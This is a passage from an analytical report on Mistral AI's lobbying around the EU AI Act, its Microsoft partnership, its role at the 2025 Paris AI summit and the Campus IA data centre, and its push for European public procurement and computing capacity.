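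O also told the committee that a developer must apply for authorisation once the training of a language model passes a certain level of computing power. Article 52 of the Act requires only that the developer notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can continue training and release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it cannot delay every large model in advance, as the authorities could under a licensing system.

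When Chatelain asked which articles caused problems, O said he didn't remember exactly.

### The Microsoft deal

Mistral and Microsoft announced their partnership on 26 February 2024, three and a half weeks after member states' ambassadors approved the AI Act and two weeks before Parliament's final vote. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. It would also sell Mistral's models through Azure, its cloud service, and provide computing power to train new ones.

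Microsoft's €15 million investment was small. Mistral's next funding round, in June 2024, valued the company at about €5.8 billion, and at that valuation €15 million would have bought roughly a quarter of 1 percent. Access to Azure's business customers was probably worth much more to Mistral.

The reaction in Parliament was still furious. The critics included Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had nearly given up on a deal on the Act in November, and Brando Benifei, the lead negotiator. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions had been a front for American tech lobbying. Green members asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as such a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest.

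The French government said it had not known about the deal in advance. Mistral replied that it remained an independent European company and that the arrangement was not exclusive, so it could sell its models through Microsoft's competitors too.

In May 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because Microsoft had not gained material influence over the company. The European Commission had said it would analyse the agreement, but it does not appear to have opened a formal case. Neither authority examined whether Mistral had been honest with legislators.

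More evidence on that question emerged in June 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work", according to *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024). If the talks began three months before the announcement, they started in late November 2023, between the non-paper and the final trilogue. If they began two months before, they started in late December, after the political deal but while France was still pressing for changes to it. Bertuzzi concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the law.

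### What the evidence supports

Critics often conflate three accusations: that O had a conflict of interest, that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft, and that Mistral misled legislators about its European independence.

The conflict of interest is well supported. O owned shares in a company that the law would regulate, lobbied publicly against that part of the law, and sat on a committee advising the government that was negotiating it. None of this required secrecy or bad faith, and he may well have believed everything he said. These facts don't prove that he broke the HATVP's conditions. Proving that would require evidence of a prohibited contact, such as a call to Le Maire about the Act, and no such evidence is public.

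The claim that Mistral was a front for Microsoft is much weaker. It rests mainly on timing and on an observation that the American giants lobbied less towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this observation to people involved in the Act, as relayed by Bertuzzi. They may be right, but this would not require any coordination. Microsoft could lobby less once a popular European start-up was making the same case, and it had no need to pay Mistral to argue for what Mistral already wanted. Showing that Mistral was a front would require evidence of instructions, payments for lobbying or a shared plan.

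The accusation that Mistral misled legislators falls somewhere in between. Much of Mistral's appeal in 2023 was that Europe needed its own AI company to avoid depending on American ones. If Smith's account is right, Mistral was at some point asking for political help on this basis while arranging to rely on Microsoft for distribution and computing power. Companies rarely disclose unfinished commercial talks, and Mistral may have had good reasons to keep quiet, but legislators would have wanted to know. If the French government's denial is true, Mistral did not tell the government either, although it was Mistral's strongest ally.

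Mistral had less to hide about its ownership. American venture capital firms had led its first two funding rounds, and this was public in 2023. In May 2026 Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that such firms held less than 30 percent of the company. He said he would have been delighted to take European ones, but that there weren't any. Asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, he said the company turned down such approaches and aimed for a stock market listing. O argued a day later that raising money abroad need not mean giving up sovereignty, which is fair when the investor gets a fraction of a percent. The stronger objection to the Microsoft deal is dependence on Microsoft's cloud.

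### How far did access explain France's position?

France's position shifted between spring 2022, when its officials drafted duties for general-purpose AI, and November 2023, when its government demanded that there be almost none. The contrast is a little misleading, because France held the Council presidency in spring 2022, and the presidency is supposed to look for a compromise rather than push its own view. Still, nothing suggests that the French government saw rules on models as a threat to French industry in 2022.

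In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and France gained a company, Mistral, that might compete with it. The state had invested in Mistral through Bpifrance, the public investment bank, which joined the company's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. After years of promoting start-ups, the government would have had reason to protect Mistral even if nobody from the company had ever visited the Élysée.

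In Germany, Aleph Alpha had no former minister among its founders, yet it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, and the German government took up the point. So a promising domestic company could get a hearing and win a government's sympathy without anyone like O. Italy joined the same campaign even though it had no comparable company.

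The German case is also some evidence that lobbying made a difference, since both governments adopted an argument that their national champion had been pressing on them. France held out longer than Germany against the December deal. O's closeness to Macron could help explain this, but so could Macron's own views on regulation, or that Mistral's prospects looked better than Aleph Alpha's.

Mistral's existence probably explains more of France's position than its access does. France would likely have opposed strict rules on foundation models even without that access. The access more plausibly affected how early and stubbornly France objected, and its decision to single out rules on models rather than ask for lower fines or more time. Polu's account of the dinner shows that Macron listened to founders, but there is no public record of what Mistral's people told him about the Act.

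## What part has Mistral played in French and EU AI policy since the 2025 Paris summit?

Since early 2025, French ministers have cited Mistral as proof that Europe can build its own AI, and EU leaders have invited its chief executive to advise them. Mistral still complains about regulation, but it now mostly asks governments for contracts, electricity and computing capacity.

### The Paris summit

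France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Britain had started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and had co-hosted the second summit with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024.

France widened the summit's agenda. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion in planned investment in France, much of it in data centres. He also said that Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world.

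Critics thought the Paris summit gave safety too little priority, and its declaration supported their view because it contained no thresholds for severe risks. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had set out to agree on such thresholds, covering risks such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. They aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Britain declined to sign the declaration, partly because it contained too little about national security. The United States also declined, but Vice President J.D. Vance objected to excessive regulation.

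The summit's defenders could point out that about 60 countries signed its statement, including China and India, and that AI's effects on jobs and energy use concern many governments that will never train an advanced model. Those concerns are a good reason to add subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why France, which had signed the Seoul statement, let the thresholds be dropped.

The summit was good publicity for Mistral. On 9 February, Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The mobile app had launched only days before, and it passed a million downloads in about two weeks. It is not known how many of those downloads were due to Macron. The effect on Mistral's business was small. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that the company's consumer activity was not significant.

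Börsen-Zeitung's *Mistral AI the superstar of the AI Action Summit in Paris* describes new or recent partnerships with Orange, Stellantis, Veolia, the telecoms group Iliad and a defence technology company, as well as a wider one with the American supplier Cisco. Mistral also announced its first French data centre, which Mensch said would cost several billion euros. That was a small part of the €109 billion in planned investment. The United Arab Emirates planned to invest €50 billion and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield €15 billion, together about 60 percent of the total.

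### Campus IA

The largest project to come out of the Emirati pledge is Campus IA, a data centre at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In May 2025 Bpifrance, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the American chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral launched a joint venture to build it. They plan to open it by 2028 and reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030, according to *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, on the blog Letters from Prometheus.

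Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy whose constituency includes the site, questioned Mensch about it at the May 2026 hearing. Saint-Martin said that France had presented the project at the summit as its flagship, that MGX had put in €35 billion, and that it would cover 100 hectares of farmland. The blog gives the investment as about €8.5 billion, which is probably the first phase. Mensch told the committee that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion over five years, including chips. At that rate, the whole 1.4-gigawatt site would cost $70 billion, more than either investment figure.

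Saint-Martin asked how a project with a Gulf investor served French digital sovereignty, and whether the word "campus" was just for show. Mensch answered that Mistral's role was "très mineur" (very minor) and that it had taken a tiny stake. He said part of the site would supply Mistral with capacity and another part would serve the hyperscalers, the giant, mostly American cloud companies. He added that he had not chosen the name and had no information on what research would happen there.

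This candid statement weakens the official account. If Mistral's part in Campus IA is very minor, the project is mainly a big data centre in France with Emirati money and an American chip partner.

Mensch defended the foreign money. He said that France has no large pension funds and that nobody in Europe's capital markets could supply such sums. He considered outside investors acceptable as long as France kept control, and noted that Bpifrance has a seat on the board.

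But Mensch also told the committee that electricity accounts for only about 10 percent of the cost of producing AI output, so if Europe merely supplies the power, 90 percent of the value goes elsewhere. This suggests that the choice of tenants for Campus IA matters more than the choice of site. How much the project helps France depends on how much of it European companies use, and Mensch did not give Mistral's share.

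### Safety promises and the Code of Practice

Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess its models' risks and which risks it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model in extreme cases. Three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex (2025) reported that the signatories were supposed to share their frameworks before it began.

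Mistral appears to have missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. They included Amazon, Microsoft and South Korea's Naver, but not Mistral.

A public framework is especially useful when a company cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. If Mistral had published a threshold for cyber risk before it released Large 4, outsiders could have checked the test results against it. Without one, they have to trust Mistral's judgement that the risk was acceptable.

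Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, but Meta refused to. The Code's safety chapter sets out how developers of systemic-risk models should meet the Act's stricter duties throughout a model's life, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

This covers much of what Mistral promised in Seoul, but the Code does not always require publication. A developer gives its framework to the Commission's AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral could therefore comply fully with the Code without keeping its Seoul promise of a public framework.

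### The campaign to postpone the Act

A week before the Code appeared, Mensch and the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would cover both the duties on general-purpose AI models, due to take effect four weeks later, and the rules for high-risk uses, due in August 2026.

Asking for a delay while preparing to comply is not dishonest. The Code offered Mistral a predictable way to meet the duties it would face if the campaign failed.

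The Commission first ruled out a pause, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, arguing that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. The EU adopted the law in June 2026. It left the duties on models in force but delayed most high-risk rules, including those for software that ranks job applicants, until 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

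This was an odd result for Mistral, which had argued since 2023 that the law should regulate uses of AI, not models. The Omnibus delayed the rules on uses but kept those on models. Cédric O, who shared Mistral's view, regretted the delay.

The delay still helps Mistral commercially. Mistral builds applications for large companies and public bodies, which may order more readily when the heaviest duties are further away. It is hard to isolate Mistral's contribution to the delay. Many of the letter's other signatories were far larger, and the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to act even without the letter.

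### From lighter rules to public orders

Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that customers had become the more urgent problem. American companies can afford to build data centres before they have buyers, but Mistral needs orders that lenders can rely on before it can borrow, build and compete for electricity. France produces about 90 terawatt-hours a year more than it uses, and Mensch expected the richest companies to claim this surplus within two years. He said EU law requires neutral access to electricity, so governments cannot reserve the surplus for European companies.

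He therefore wanted governments to buy more European AI on long contracts. By his rough estimate, public bodies provided 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, half of that from France. Luxembourg was using Mistral's products across its central administration. France was using them on a much smaller scale, although its president had advertised Le Chat on television more than a year earlier.

Some of the figures Mensch used to show the urgency are inconsistent. He predicted that Europe would soon spend a tenth of its payroll, about €1 trillion a year, on AI. Later in the hearing he used the same tenth to arrive at 400 gigawatts of computing, which would cost 20 trillion to build and bring in 8 trillion a year. The second revenue figure is eight times the first. At his own rate of about 20 billion in revenue per gigawatt, €1 trillion would support roughly 50 gigawatts. That would still be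 an enormous building programme, but the €1 trillion figure is much weaker support for the claim that Europe needs 400.

He also said that public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP. That is roughly the size of all government spending, much of which goes on pensions, benefits and salaries. Mistral AI's 2026 policy playbook, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, puts public procurement at €2 trillion a year, little more than a tenth of the EU's output.

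The playbook has 22 measures, ranging from a fast visa for AI specialists to a shared archive of public-domain works. The main requests concern purchasing, power and computing:

- Public bodies would give preference to European-controlled suppliers in strategic sectors. They could buy elsewhere if no suitable European product existed, the need was urgent or their systems had to work together.
- Governments would commit in advance to buying computing capacity from European providers.
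- Businesses would get a 20 percent tax credit for using certified European AI infrastructure, and small firms 30 percent.
- Energy planners would give priority to dense AI data centres, with faster permits and grid connections.

Mistral also asks for simpler digital laws, clearer thresholds for systemic-risk models and no new rules until the relevant standards exist. But several of its proposals would add rules. For example, AI providers with revenue above €500 million would need an independently checked account of their systems' environmental impact before they could bid for public contracts, and would include it in the technical documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act already requires. Mistral has a head start because it carried out such an assessment with the French environment agency in 2025.

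Another proposal would impose a levy on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe to support new cultural work. In return, providers could train on material from the open web without being liable for it. Mistral also wants to require training in the EU above a new compute threshold to run on certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses.

These ideas are hard to reconcile with Mensch's testimony that regulating to defend Europe against American companies doesn't work. A purchasing preference differs from a compliance duty because it brings the supplier income rather than paperwork, but the training requirement and the environmental report are both compliance duties.

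The preference can also hurt buyers. A hospital required to choose a European model may get a worse one, since Mistral's models still trail the leading American ones. The exception for cases without a suitable European alternative could prevent this, but only if the hospital gets to decide what is suitable.

Governments have so far offered much less than Mistral wants. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, according to Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026). Mistral alone planned to spend €1 billion on research and development that year. At Mensch's price per gigawatt, €655 million would buy less than 20 megawatts.

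The EU's plans are larger but slow. At the Paris summit, the Commission promised to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. By November 2026, the plan for seven of these had stalled in a dispute over the next EU budget, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### "Build or surrender"

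Mistral's warning about dependence briefly came true in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days because of the US government's security concerns. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes European banks, hospitals and government departments suddenly losing their best tools. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the episode made Mistral's offer more attractive, though the company itself relies on American technology.

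Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless argued that September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. Her argument is well supported. Only 20 percent of EU companies used AI in 2025, a figure Mistral cites in its own playbook, so the quickest gains may come from getting the other 80 percent to use existing models. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, also considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and would build applications on models bought from other companies, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026).

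Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay, "Build or surrender". He called leaving the most advanced models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He argued that Europe made this mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions remain available. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needs its own models. He said that software firms now spend part of their budgets on AI instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models that money goes to the United States.

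The €260 billion reflects Europe's dependence on American suppliers, but much of it goes to things other than AI models, and a successful Mistral would win back only some of it.

The June suspension is better evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Mensch's. It shows the danger of relying on a closed model that someone else hosts. A European company can avoid this by downloading an open model from any country and running it in Europe. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer halved its costs by replacing Mistral with the open Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, run on European servers.

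Users of open models still depend on the developers, who decide whether to publish the next version and on what terms. Mistral itself attached a stricter licence to Large 4 than to Large 3. But a bank that already has a working copy can keep using it for months while it looks for a replacement, whereas users of a suspended model lose it at once. Europe's need for its own frontier developer therefore depends on how likely the Chinese companies are to stop publishing their models and how quickly Mistral could fill the gap. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

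On 13 November, in Dublin, the EU's leaders held their first summit on AI. They invited two outsiders to brief them: Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about AI's dangers. Mensch told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead but needed speed, money and coordination between member states, and that decisions in the next two years would shape the industry for a decade. Guancha's *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026) contrasted his message with calls that year by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development.

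On 2 December Mistral joined Airbus, BMW and other large European companies in a pledge to speed up AI development in Europe. Their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Large industrial customers can give Mistral some of the demand it needs, but governments would have to grant the purchasing preference and priority access to power that it also wants.
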